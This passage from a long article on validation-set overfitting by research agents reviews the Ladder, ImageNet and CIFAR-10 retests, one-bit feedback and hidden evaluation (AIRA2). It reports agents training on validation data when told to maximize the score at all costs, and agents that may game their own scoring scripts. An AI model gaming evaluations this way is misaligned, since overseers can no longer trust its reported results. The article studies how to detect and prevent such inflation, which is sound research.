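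The Ladder's guarantee is still loose at realistic sizes. For 500 candidates and 5,000 examples, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees accuracy only to within about 20 points, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did much better than that against random guessing. Among 500 sets of random guesses, only about seven would set a new record even with no margin, so the agent has little to base its vote on. In an experiment with 4,000 validation labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased as the guesses accumulated, while the Ladder's bias stayed about as small as the bias from picking the best random guess.

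Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. A candidate must beat the best so far by one standard error of the difference between them, measured on the same examples. This is a lenient test of any single improvement, but its main purpose is to limit how often the agent gets a new score. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's.

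Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n validation examples to accurately score many more than n² candidates that an adversary chooses adaptively. The Ladder avoids this limit by guaranteeing an accurate score only for the best candidate so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) introduces a randomized version with a better error guarantee and presents a new attack that separates this version from earlier leaderboard algorithms.

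### New test sets for old benchmarks

Image classification offered a good test of whether this happens in practice. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the same sources, followed the original labeling instructions, and tested a decade's worth of models on the new sets.

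Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. Sampling error could explain only about one point. The two main remaining explanations were that researchers had fitted their models to the old test images or that the new images were harder.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so if adaptive overfitting were the cause, they should have lost more accuracy than older models, but they lost less. On ImageNet, AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Across all models, each point gained on the old test set corresponded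 to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of the newly collected images.

This is strong evidence that the progress was real, but it doesn't rule out some adaptive overfitting. A harder test leaves more mistakes for a better model to fix, which makes its lead look larger and could hide a small amount of overfitting.

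Kaggle's contests avoid this difficulty because the public and private leaderboards usually use different parts of one data set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two leaderboards across 120 competitions. Participants had tested their models on the public set repeatedly, while Kaggle used the private set only once, for the final ranking. The study found little evidence of substantial overfitting, across subject areas, types of model and competitors. In the photo contest that Blum and Hardt analyzed, the leading entries tended to do slightly better on the private data, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

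Automatic hyperparameter search resembles an agent's loop more closely than either of these. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a person or a program chooses before training. A search program can try hundreds of combinations against one validation set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed a large collection of such searches to look for overtuning, which occurs when a search replaces its current best configuration with one that has a better validation score but a worse true error. For example, a search might replace a configuration that has a validation accuracy of 90% and a true accuracy of 88% with one that has a validation accuracy of 91% but a true accuracy of 87.5%, so continuing the search made the result worse. A validation score can also be too optimistic without overtuning, if the configuration it favors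 is still the best one found.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning. In the rest it was typically mild but occasionally severe, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that it is more common than people had assumed. This is compatible with the benchmark studies, because large gains can hold up across a field even if an individual search, late in its run, replaces a better model with a slightly worse one.

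### Why people overfitted so little

One likely reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, which also reduces selection bias. If two classifiers disagree on only 4% of 5,000 validation examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most 0.28 points. If both were 80% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Blum and Hardt saw this similarity in the photo contest. When they split the private data in different ways, the top 50 scores tended to rise and fall together.

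Another is that many benchmarks have more than two classes. In the coin-flip example, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, but with a thousand classes it rules out only one. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that for m classes the worst possible inflation is at most about the larger of √(k/(mn)) and k/n, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With k = 500 queries, n = 5,000 examples and ten classes, that is roughly a third of √(k/n), the bound for two classes. The result is about accuracy, so it does not directly cover bits per byte, the score used in autoresearch.

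Researchers may also use less of the feedback than they could. Blum and Hardt point out that people who check only whether their latest model scores well above their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest a related explanation, which is that successful recipes are short lists of familiar choices with little room for details of the validation set.

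Moritz Hardt, a co-author of *The Ladder* and the Kaggle study, now says benchmarks should have failed. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them on the internet and used them freely, and more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. Hardt argues that the ranking of models carries over from one data set to another, but their accuracies do not. The ImageNet rankings held even on ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size.

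Hardt does not assume this will last. The essay, which introduces his book on benchmarks, says the field got away with neglecting its methods "mostly by sheer luck". Rankings are less stable on the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

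Stable rankings are also less reassuring for an agent, because agents often choose between candidates that are almost equally good. In Recht and colleagues' study, the first- and fourth-placed models on the original ImageNet images were 0.4 points apart. On the new images both scored 72.2%, and the model that had been fourth came first. Well-known architectures usually differ in score by much more than the late gains in an agent's search.

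### What agents could change

Agents can use a validation set far more often than most people did. The 200 teams in the photo contest averaged nine submissions each, while Karpathy's run included 700 experiments. In the worst case, inflation grows with the square root of the number of queries, so 700 experiments would produce about nine times as much inflation as nine submissions on a validation set of the same size. For a fixed list of candidates, the difference would be much smaller.

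Speed also removes some of the checks that slowed people down. According to Hardt's essay, researchers often developed an architecture on CIFAR-10 and then scaled it up to ImageNet, so they soon tested promising ideas on different data. An agent in a five-minute loop can build hundreds of changes on an idea before anyone tests it on other data. It can also keep an exact log of every score and look for patterns in it. The keep-or-revert rule in autoresearch resembles a Ladder with no margin, but the agent still sees the exact score of every failed run and can use it to choose the next change.

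How much an agent can exploit those scores depends on what it submits. If it can submit any list of predictions, as the agents in Wen and colleagues' study could, it can carry out the random-guess attack as described. An agent that submits training code and never handles the predictions has a harder time targeting individual examples, but it can still choose seeds and settings that happen to suit the validation set.

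People also had reasons to avoid overfitting. A Kaggle competitor who overfits the public leaderboard gains nothing, since the private one decides the winner. An agent told only to improve the validation score has no such reason. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those agents had the data as well as the scores, so the result shows what agents will do given the opportunity, not how much an ordinary loop overfits. In the same study's ordinary searches, agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far, which suggests that they had little need for the exact scores.

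## Testing a gain with less feedback or a short recipe

A recipe only a few words long cannot carry much detail about a particular validation set. If someone who has never seen the validation data can follow it and reach the same score, the score probably comes from the recipe rather than from overfitting to the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues built two tests for research agents on this idea. In one, a fresh agent has to reproduce a result from a very short prompt. In the other, the searching agent learns only whether each model beat the best so far. They also told some agents to overfit, to see whether the short prompt would expose it.

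### Counting short descriptions

A description of k bits can take at most 2^k forms. If a reader can turn each of them into a model without looking at the validation set, there is a list of at most 2^k possible models that does not depend on the validation data. An agent may react to hundreds of scores on the way to its recipe, but it can only end up at an entry on that list. The bound for a fixed list of classifiers therefore applies, with 2^k as the number of classifiers. With 95% probability, every model on the list has a true accuracy within

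ε = √((k × ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n)

of its score on n validation examples. With 5,000 examples, the margin is 4.2 percentage points for 20 bits, 8.5 points for 100 bits and 26 points for 1,000 bits. Dwork and colleagues applied this argument to adaptive searches in 2015.

The bound is useless if k counts a neural network's weights, which take up millions of bits. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, measured the length of the training recipe instead. They imagined a reader who knows everything about machine learning up to the day the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. This reader understands "Train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than ImageNet. Batch normalization came later and may have become popular because it worked well on ImageNet, so the recipe has to explain it, which takes about 100 bits. The recipe must also work for most random initializations,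 which rules out a score that depends on one lucky seed.

Arora and Zhang counted between 426 and 1,032 bits in the recipe for ResNet-152, an image classifier. The count depends on how they measured English text and on whether the reader already knows the training procedure of AlexNet, whose developers had worked on an earlier version of the ImageNet data. ResNet-152's top five guesses missed the right label on 4.49% of 50,000 images. The upper bound on its population error is between 7.4% and 9.5%, depending on the bit count. That margin is wide, but it does not grow with the number of models that researchers tried.

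### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

A researcher cannot forget validation scores they have seen, but a new copy of an agent has no information about an earlier run except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues could therefore use a new copy as a real reader in place of the imaginary one.

The experiment gave three jobs to separate copies of Claude Opus. An explorer edited training code for up to several hundred iterations and saw each model's validation score, but not the validation examples. Whenever the explorer set a new best score, a compressor read its logs and code and described the strategy in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. Other agents checked the draft for missing or ambiguous details. A reproducer then received the short prompt and the training data, but not the explorer's code, logs or scores. It wrote its own training script and was told not to tune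 settings or try several seeds. The experimenters then scored the resulting model.

The eight tasks ranged from predicting income from census records to training a small language model on Wikipedia text. For SST-2, where the task is to classify a sentence's opinion as positive or negative, one prompt named only a pretrained model and a few settings. A prompt for the language model was much denser. It began "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias", which specifies 12 layers, a width of 768, six attention heads of size 128 and several design choices that another expert would recognize.

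The explorers set 41 new bests, which the study calls checkpoints, across the eight tasks. At 38 of them, the reproducer with a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10, where the prompt left out details that mattered. Doubling the prompt to 64 tokens did not change the count.

Bertran and colleagues compressed one language-model strategy further, into prompts of 64 tokens down to 4, and gave each prompt to five reproducers. The explorer's model differed from the defaults in about 30 ways. Performance on untouched data held up down to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer specified the batch size, the width of the feed-forward layers or a normalization step inside attention. So most of the 30 choices were either unimportant or ones that the reproducer would make anyway.

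To test whether the reproducers did well only because Claude already knows how to train good models, Bertran and colleagues ran reproducers with a blank prompt, three times on each of six tasks. These runs did about as well as the explorer's first model and did not approach its later ones. On a synthetic gene-expression task, reproducers with a blank prompt averaged 61.8% accuracy, whereas explorers in the one-bit experiment reached 74.9%. The prompt therefore conveyed something that Claude did not already know to do.

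On other tasks the 5% criterion is too lenient to show this. Blank prompts reached 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on the census task, while the best models in the one-bit experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%. A reproducer with no strategy would pass on both tasks, because it would fall short by only about 3.5%. These two tasks account for eight of the 38 successes. The gene-expression task and the language model are better evidence, because the wrong prompt, or none, made a visible difference.

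The reproductions also don't show that short recipes are why agents rarely overfit. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks, so there was little overfitting to explain. The large validation sets could account for much of this result by themselves. Each classification task had at least 5,000 validation examples, and on CIFAR-10 at 94% accuracy, picking the best of several hundred equally good candidates would inflate the score by only about one point.

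### How much a short prompt could hide

The formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt is much weaker than the experimental results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can hold 16.6 bits, so 32 tokens can hold about 530 bits. The description-length bound then allows a gap of about 20 points on 5,000 examples.

This is partly because a short prompt could hide that much. In the coin-flip attack with 500 sets of guesses, recording which sets to reverse takes 500 bits, which would just about fit into 32 tokens. With those bits, a reproducer that could regenerate the same guesses would get the same inflated score.

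Ordinary descriptions of training strategies are not arbitrary strings of tokens, and a better bound could take this into account. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured each prompt's length in bits using the probability a language model assigns to it. A prompt with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so natural phrases need few bits and arbitrary strings need many. For a classifier that labels ImageNet pictures from text prompts, this gave a guaranteed error of at most 32%, within 6 points of the actual test error. A research strategy that takes 100 bits to describe would have a margin of 8.5 points on 5,000 examples, less than half the margin for 32 arbitrary tokens.

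The method does not carry over directly, because a language model would also assign a low probability to "6h128 rope rmsn". *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* describes a related weakness when data are scarce, since any language model that has not adapted to the task assigns a low probability to an unusual prompt. Bertran and colleagues leave open which language model would suit agents' shorthand. For now, the evidence from reproduction is mainly experimental.

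### Telling the agent only yes or no

One-bit feedback limits what the explorer can learn about the validation set in the first place. It gives stronger guarantees than the short prompt, and they apply to the explorer's own models. Before the run, the experimenter fixes the maximum number of queries, which was 50 in this study, and the maximum number of improvements, which was 7. The procedure is as follows:

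1. The explorer trains a model and submits it.
2. The evaluator computes its validation error.
3. If the error is lower than the best so far, the model becomes the new best and the explorer gets the reply "improved". Otherwise the reply is "not improved".
4. The run ends at the fiftieth query or the seventh improvement, whichever comes first.

The original Ladder reports a rounded score when a model improves by more than a set margin. This version has no margin but never reveals a score.

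The explorer learns little from the validation set. If its training data and random choices are fixed, its next model depends only on the replies it receives. Each sequence of replies therefore leads to one particular model, which anyone could in principle produce without the validation set by feeding the explorer made-up replies. The bound has to cover a list of these models, with one entry for each possible sequence.

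That number is small because improvements are rare. The first model always counts as an improvement, since it has nothing to beat. The second improvement could come at any of the other 49 queries, so 49 sequences lead to it. For the improvement numbered j, the count is the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49:

N_j = C(49, j − 1)

For the seventh improvement this is about 14 million. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error equally among the seven checkpoints, which gives each one a margin of

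ε_j = √(ln(2 × N_j × 7 / 0.05) / 2n)

With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points at the first checkpoint and 4.7 points at the seventh. If the explorer saw exact scores instead, the same argument would give a margin of about 20 points for the fiftieth model. The experimenter has to choose both limits before the run, because choosing them afterwards to get a narrow margin would invalidate the calculation.

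Dwork and colleagues had already used the counting argument in 2015 for SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops after a fixed number of "yes" answers. Bertran and colleagues applied the argument to agents and compared the resulting intervals with scores on untouched data.

They also narrowed the intervals for classification. The formula above allows for the largest possible sampling error, which occurs at 50% accuracy. A classifier that is right 94% of the time has less than half that error. On CIFAR-10, accounting for this reduced the final margin from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Across the five classification tasks, margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

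Because all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% probability, they can show progress between checkpoints. The last CIFAR-10 model scored 93.9% on the validation set, and the lower end of its interval puts its population accuracy at 91.4% or more. If an earlier checkpoint's interval ends below 91.4%, the later model must be better, however the agent found it. Bertran and colleagues report that the intervals were narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier checkpoints.

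These intervals cannot confirm a gain at every step. With the wider margins for 5,000 examples, the seventh model would have to score more than 7.1 points above the first before their intervals stopped overlapping. The scores of neighboring checkpoints late in a run would usually differ by much less. Longer searches also need more data. On a classification task with 5,000 validation examples, a run with 700 queries and 20 improvements, like Karpathy's, would have a final margin of about 9.6 points before any tightening.

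With three runs per condition, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those with exact scores, or slightly better, for all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents often choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. An agent can also set aside some of its training data and compare candidates there in detail.

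Reducing feedback can sometimes do harm, though. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly revise programs using reports on test cases. With full reports, one ordinary revision method repaired 52% of partly failing programs on the next turn. It repaired 36% when the agents saw only an overall score and a count of valid cases, and 41% when the reports left out only the error messages. The submitted programs' scores also fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Error messages show why a program does not work, unlike a yes-or-no answer. In model training, an agent can usually get this information from the training data, so an evaluator can withhold validation scores without hiding the reason for a crash.

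### Testing each improvement before accepting it

The one-bit procedure accepts any improvement, however small. Its intervals limit how much a model's score can overstate its accuracy, but some of the steps that led to the model may still have raised the score only by luck. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method that combines yes-or-no feedback with a statistical test of every step.

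REUSE compares each candidate with the current model on the examples where one is right and the other is wrong. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these disagreements on average. A candidate with an even chance of winning each one would win at least 60 out of 100 about 2.8% of the time. This test is much more sensitive than comparing separate intervals for the two models, because examples on which both models agree don't add noise.

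The agent still learns which candidates passed, so its later candidates can depend on the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues handle this by dividing the 5% allowance for error among all the comparisons that any sequence of earlier decisions could have led to. With eight candidates per round, the allowance for one comparison in round t, after p accepted improvements, is

0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × 8^(p+1)]

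In the first round this is about 0.0016. By round 100, after three accepted improvements, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so only a very large improvement could pass. REUSE uses most of the allowance early, when an agent is most likely to find large gains.

Sun and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicts forest cover. A small language model proposed changes for 200 rounds. It received detailed feedback from a separate development set but only yes-or-no decisions from the evaluation set. They repeated the search 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples. Accepting the best-scoring candidate in each round led to about 390 accepted changes, 75 of which did not improve accuracy on 50,000 untouched examples. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of which improved accuracy on those examples.

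However, the final models were almost equally good, with accuracy rising by 7.04 points under the simple rule and 7.02 under REUSE. False improvements did little lasting harm in this case, much as in Hu and Tang's experiments, where stricter acceptance rules did not produce better instructions. REUSE does improve the record of the search. A researcher who wants to know which changes helped can rely on the ones REUSE accepted, but will miss many small gains.

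### Agents that overfit on purpose

The ordinary explorers had not overfitted, so they could not show whether failure to reproduce is a useful warning sign. Bertran and colleagues therefore gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to maximize validation performance by any means. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier, for instance by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and adding errors to 10% of the training and validation labels, which rewards memorization.

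On every task, agents discovered they could raise the score by training on the validation data. Some mixed it into the training set, and others fine-tuned a finished model on it. At first, the explorer's validation score, its holdout score and the reproducer's score usually moved together. Once the explorer began training on the validation examples, its validation score kept improving while its holdout score stalled or fell. The score of a fresh agent with a 128-token prompt moved with the holdout score, because that agent had no validation data to train on.

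Bertran and colleagues counted a checkpoint as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score, and counted reproduction as a failure if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. The 102 checkpoints divided as follows:

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (gap above 10%) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted (gap of 10% or less) | 6 | 58 |

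The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64. False alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged checkpoints where overfitting is rarer. If only 2% of checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about 18% of the flagged checkpoints would be overfitted. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to look at the code and retest the model on fresh data, since the prompt may just have left out something important.

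The perfect detection rate also depends on the two thresholds. If a reproducer does about as well as the explorer does on holdout data, any score inflated by more than 10% will exceed the reproducer's by more than 5%, but a score inflated by 2% or 3% will usually pass. The test as run would therefore miss ordinary selection bias, such as the 1.4 points from picking the best of 100 equally good classifiers. Catching this bias would require a threshold close to the noise floor and several reproducers for each prompt.

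Training directly on validation examples is also among the most blatant forms of overfitting. Bertran and colleagues did not test agents that saw only the scores but exploited them aggressively, for example by rerunning a model until it scored well or by combining many lucky models. A lucky seed is a particular problem because a recipe can specify it in only a token or two. A reproducer that used the same seed could repeat the lucky result, so Arora and Zhang required a recipe to work for most initializations.

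### What can pass both tests

The description-length bound covers the model that the fresh agent trained, because that model depends on the validation set only through the prompt. The bound does not cover the explorer's original model, even if the reproduction is perfect, because that model might contain validation-specific fitting in addition to a good recipe. Anyone who wants the guarantee to apply to the model they use can keep the fresh agent's model.

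Both guarantees also assume that the agent knows nothing about the validation set beyond what the experimenter reveals, but a language model may have seen a public benchmark during training. Bertran and colleagues argue that this did not have a large effect, because explorers needed many iterations to find their best models and reproducers did worse when the prompt was too short. In the ImageNet experiments, they also banned pretrained models, which might have trained on the validation images. But they acknowledge that only data collected after the language model's training would settle the question.

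Claude knows a lot about which methods work on CIFAR-10, and researchers learned much of that by testing models on the same public images that the study used for validation. In Arora and Zhang's terms, the reproducer is therefore well informed but not unbiased. Comparing validation and holdout scores would not reveal the bias, because for most tasks the holdout was the other half of the same public evaluation data. A recipe that the field had tuned to those images would look equally good on both halves. The synthetic gene-expression task avoids this problem because researchers have not tuned methods on its data, and all four of its checkpoints reproduced from 32 tokens.

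Some kinds of inflation would reproduce perfectly. If copies of test examples have leaked into the training data, the explorer and the reproducer both train on them, and both scores rise. Limiting feedback to one bit does not help, because the leak comes through the training data rather than the evaluator's replies. Inflation from an evaluator bug that favors a certain kind of model would also reproduce, because the same code scores both agents' work.

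## When the agent does its own scoring

Limiting an agent's feedback works only if someone else holds the validation labels and computes the scores. Many research agents do both themselves. The agent writes a script that splits the labeled data, trains a model on one part, scores it on the rest and prints the result, and the search keeps the script with the best score. Each candidate includes both a model and the code that scores it, so it can win because the model is better or because the scoring code inflates the result.

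Agents often score their own work on MLE-bench's Kaggle competitions because the benchmark returns no scores during a run. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's reported results kept improving over 24 hours while its test results levelled off, which they attributed to overfitting. In 2026, many of the same researchers re-examined the problem and concluded that unreliable scoring had caused most of it.

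### How a search picks out scoring errors

A mistake in evaluation code can lower a model's score as easily as raise it. But the search drops low scores and keeps high ones, so the mistakes that survive mostly inflate scores. This is the winner's curse again, except that the effect of a coding error can be far larger than sampling noise and does not shrink as the validation set grows.

Ordinary noise also increases because each script draws its own validation split. One candidate may get an easy set and another a hard one, which makes selection bias larger than if all candidates were tested on the same examples.

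The agent also chooses how many examples to hold back for testing. Imagine 100 classifiers that are all 80% accurate, half of them tested on 5,000 examples and half on 500. The best score will be about 81.3% among those tested on 5,000 examples and about 84.0% among those tested on 500, so the search will almost always choose a classifier with the less reliable test. An agent can have a good reason for a small validation split, since it leaves more data for training.

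Toledo and colleagues' agents used five-fold cross-validation, which makes the score depend less on a lucky split. The script divides the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts. It then averages the models' scores on the parts they did not see, so each labeled example is scored once. But this takes five training runs per candidate, and every script has to implement it correctly.

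Two scripts can also print a "validation score" that measures different things. One may remove unusual rows before scoring while the other keeps them, or one may report the last version of a model and the other the best version seen during training. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* argues that, in the quick tests agents use to screen ideas, comparisons between candidates are unreliable when each candidate defines its own evaluation, even if no script contains a bug.

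Toledo and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, extract the validation score for the search from each script's printed output. A script may print dozens of numbers, including training losses and the scores of individual folds, and extracting the wrong one changes the ranking. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fragile parsing often produced wrong or missing scores. When a score is missing, the search may discard a good model.

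The appendix to *AIRA2* describes a bug that made a model look perfect. The task, from a Kaggle competition, was to predict which of two chatbots won a comparison or whether they tied. The score was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A model that always gives each outcome a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10, and a perfect model scores 0.

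The agent's script stored the correct outcomes as column names, such as "winner_model_a", but set scikit-learn's scoring function to use the numbers 0, 1 and 2. A comment in the code shows that the agent thought the outcomes were stored as numbers. The function could not match the names to the numbers, but it raised no error and returned 0.0 for any predictions.

No later candidate can beat a log loss of zero. A greedy search, which always revises the best script so far, would keep revising this one, and the revisions would probably inherit the faulty scoring code. Repeating the run with new seeds would not expose the problem, because the script prints 0.0 every time. Even if only one script in a hundred had such a bug, a search over 100 scripts would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty script, which it would then select.

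### Better reported scores without better test results

Much of the 2025 study concerned AIDE, an agent that grows a tree of Python scripts. It writes a few drafts, then repeatedly has a language model make one change to the script with the best score. Toledo and colleagues compared AIDE with their own agents, which revised scripts differently or searched less greedily. One used evolutionary search, which keeps a population of scripts and sometimes combines two of them. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, which also spends time on branches without the best score. The agents had 24 hours and one GPU for each of the 22 simplest competitions in MLE-bench.

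Toledo and colleagues plotted two medal rates for AIDE over the 24 hours, averaged over 20 runs. The first, which treated AIDE's reported validation scores as its test scores, kept rising. The second, based on scores from the real test sets, levelled off and dipped slightly toward the end.

To measure how much this gap lowered the medal rate, the researchers gave the agents test scores, which no real competitor would have. When test scores guided both the search and the final choice, the medal rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with tree search, 12.4 with evolutionary search, 15 with a greedy version of their own agent and 16.6 with AIDE. When the agents searched as usual and used test scores only to choose the final submission, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 points. This was the whole gain from using test scores throughout for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it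 for the greedy agents, so the agents had usually found better models than the ones they submitted.

The validation scores were still useful, because the scripts with the highest scores tended to include one of the best on the test set. An agent allowed to submit its top three scripts instead of one would therefore do considerably better.

However, these experiments overstate how much agents could gain from better validation. An agent that chooses the highest of many test scores and reports it benefits from luck on the test set. Scoring the chosen model on a second, untouched test set would have removed the part of the gain that comes from luck.

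Toledo and colleagues called the gap systematic overfitting and suggested that it might fundamentally limit AIDE's performance. But when they ran the search for up to five days, their own agents kept improving after the first 24 hours.

### Fixed splits and hidden labels

*AIRA2* takes scoring away from the agent. The system, also called AIRA2, runs several agents in parallel and combines their work in an evolutionary search. Its scoring procedure, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

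1. Before the search starts, the system divides the labeled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run uses the same division.
2. An agent sees only the training labels. It writes and tests a solution, then submits it.
3. The system runs the solution in a separate container (an isolated software environment) and scores its predictions on the search set. The agent learns the score but never sees the labels.
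4. When time runs out, the system chooses the candidate with the best score on the last 10%, which neither the agents nor the search have used.

The competition's test set then measures how well the chosen candidate does. The agents give up a fifth of their labeled data for the procedure, and the system does not retrain the chosen candidate on the full data. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each task, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect agents could do this themselves.

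They tested the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions of mixed difficulty, planning three 72-hour runs for each. Instead of relying on medals, they mainly used percentile rank, which for rank R among N entries is

percentile rank = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1)

An agent that would have placed 101st out of 1,001 scores 90. Unlike a medal rate, this score also reflects progress such as a move from the 5th percentile to the 55th. The table gives the average scores for four versions of the system, all using the same language model.

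| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| One GPU, hidden evaluation | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, hidden evaluation, no evolutionary search | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

By these figures, hidden evaluation added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4 and does not explain the difference. The medal rates in the paper's results are consistent with 90 runs with hidden evaluation and 101 without it, so the two sets of figures may weight the competitions differently. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect is large by either set of figures.

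Reliable scoring helped more on these tasks than having eight times as many GPUs. An agent that scored its own work on eight GPUs did no better after 24 hours than an agent with hidden evaluation on one GPU, and after 72 hours it was 7 points behind.

It is safer to say that the self-scoring version stopped improving than that it got worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that it peaked early and then declined, as AIDE had, but its average fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, well within the error, and its medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

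Unreliable scores can also distort comparisons between search methods. In the 2025 study, tree search and evolutionary search had no advantage over greedy search when all three used AIDE's method of revising scripts. Toledo and colleagues concluded that this revision method was the bottleneck. *AIRA2* adds that evaluation noise confounds the result, because a better search method cannot outperform a simpler one if the scores guiding it are wrong.

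### Noise or memorization

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the agents in earlier studies had followed noisy scores rather than memorized their validation data. They tested this by choosing the final candidate either by its search-set score or by its score on the untouched 10%. If agents were overfitting the search set, candidates chosen by search-set score should have done worse on the test set as the search went on, and choosing with the untouched 10% should have worked clearly better. Instead, average test performance rose throughout, and the two methods performed almost equally well.

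Other numbers in the same study support them. The self-scoring version was already 16.5 points behind after three hours and only slightly further behind after 72, whereas overfitting through repeated use builds up over a search. At 24 hours, hidden evaluation raised the share of runs with any medal from 46.5% to 57.8%, but the share with gold only from 30.7% to 32.2%. This roughly fits self-scoring ruining some runs completely and leaving others unaffected, as a bug like the log-loss error would. The medal results are only a hint, because each share has a standard error of about 5 points.

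The experiment does not rule out memorization in the earlier agents, because the new procedure both made the scores consistent and took away the validation labels. An agent that has the labels can train on them, by mistake or on purpose, as some of Bertran and colleagues' agents did. Under hidden evaluation, agents that saw only their scores on a fixed set did not noticeably overfit it, but this result does not show what agents with access to the labels had been doing.

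AIRA2 also received relatively few scores. The paper estimates that an ordinary agent can evaluate about 1 to 20 candidates a day on the heavier tasks. At that rate, eight workers would evaluate about 24 to 480 in three days. People had used public benchmarks far more than that without much harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that real overfitting could become a problem once agents have more computing power.

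A rising average can also hide declines on individual tasks. AIRA2's percentile rank fell from 96.3 at 12 hours to 93.7 at 72 hours in a competition on tweet sentiment, and from 38.8 to 37.0 in one on taxi fares. With so few runs per task, chance could easily explain both declines.

"Noise" is also an imprecise name for what went wrong. Evaluating the model again on other data would expose a lucky split, which is random, but the log-loss bug gives the same wrong answer every time. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed the whole procedure at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the 15 points came from lucky splits, bugs, parsing errors or agents that gamed their own scores. The separate set for the final choice contributed little, so the remaining candidates are the fixed splits, the hidden labels and the external scoring. Researchers could separate the effects of splitting and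 scoring by letting agents draw their own splits while an external program computes the scores, and then doing the reverse.

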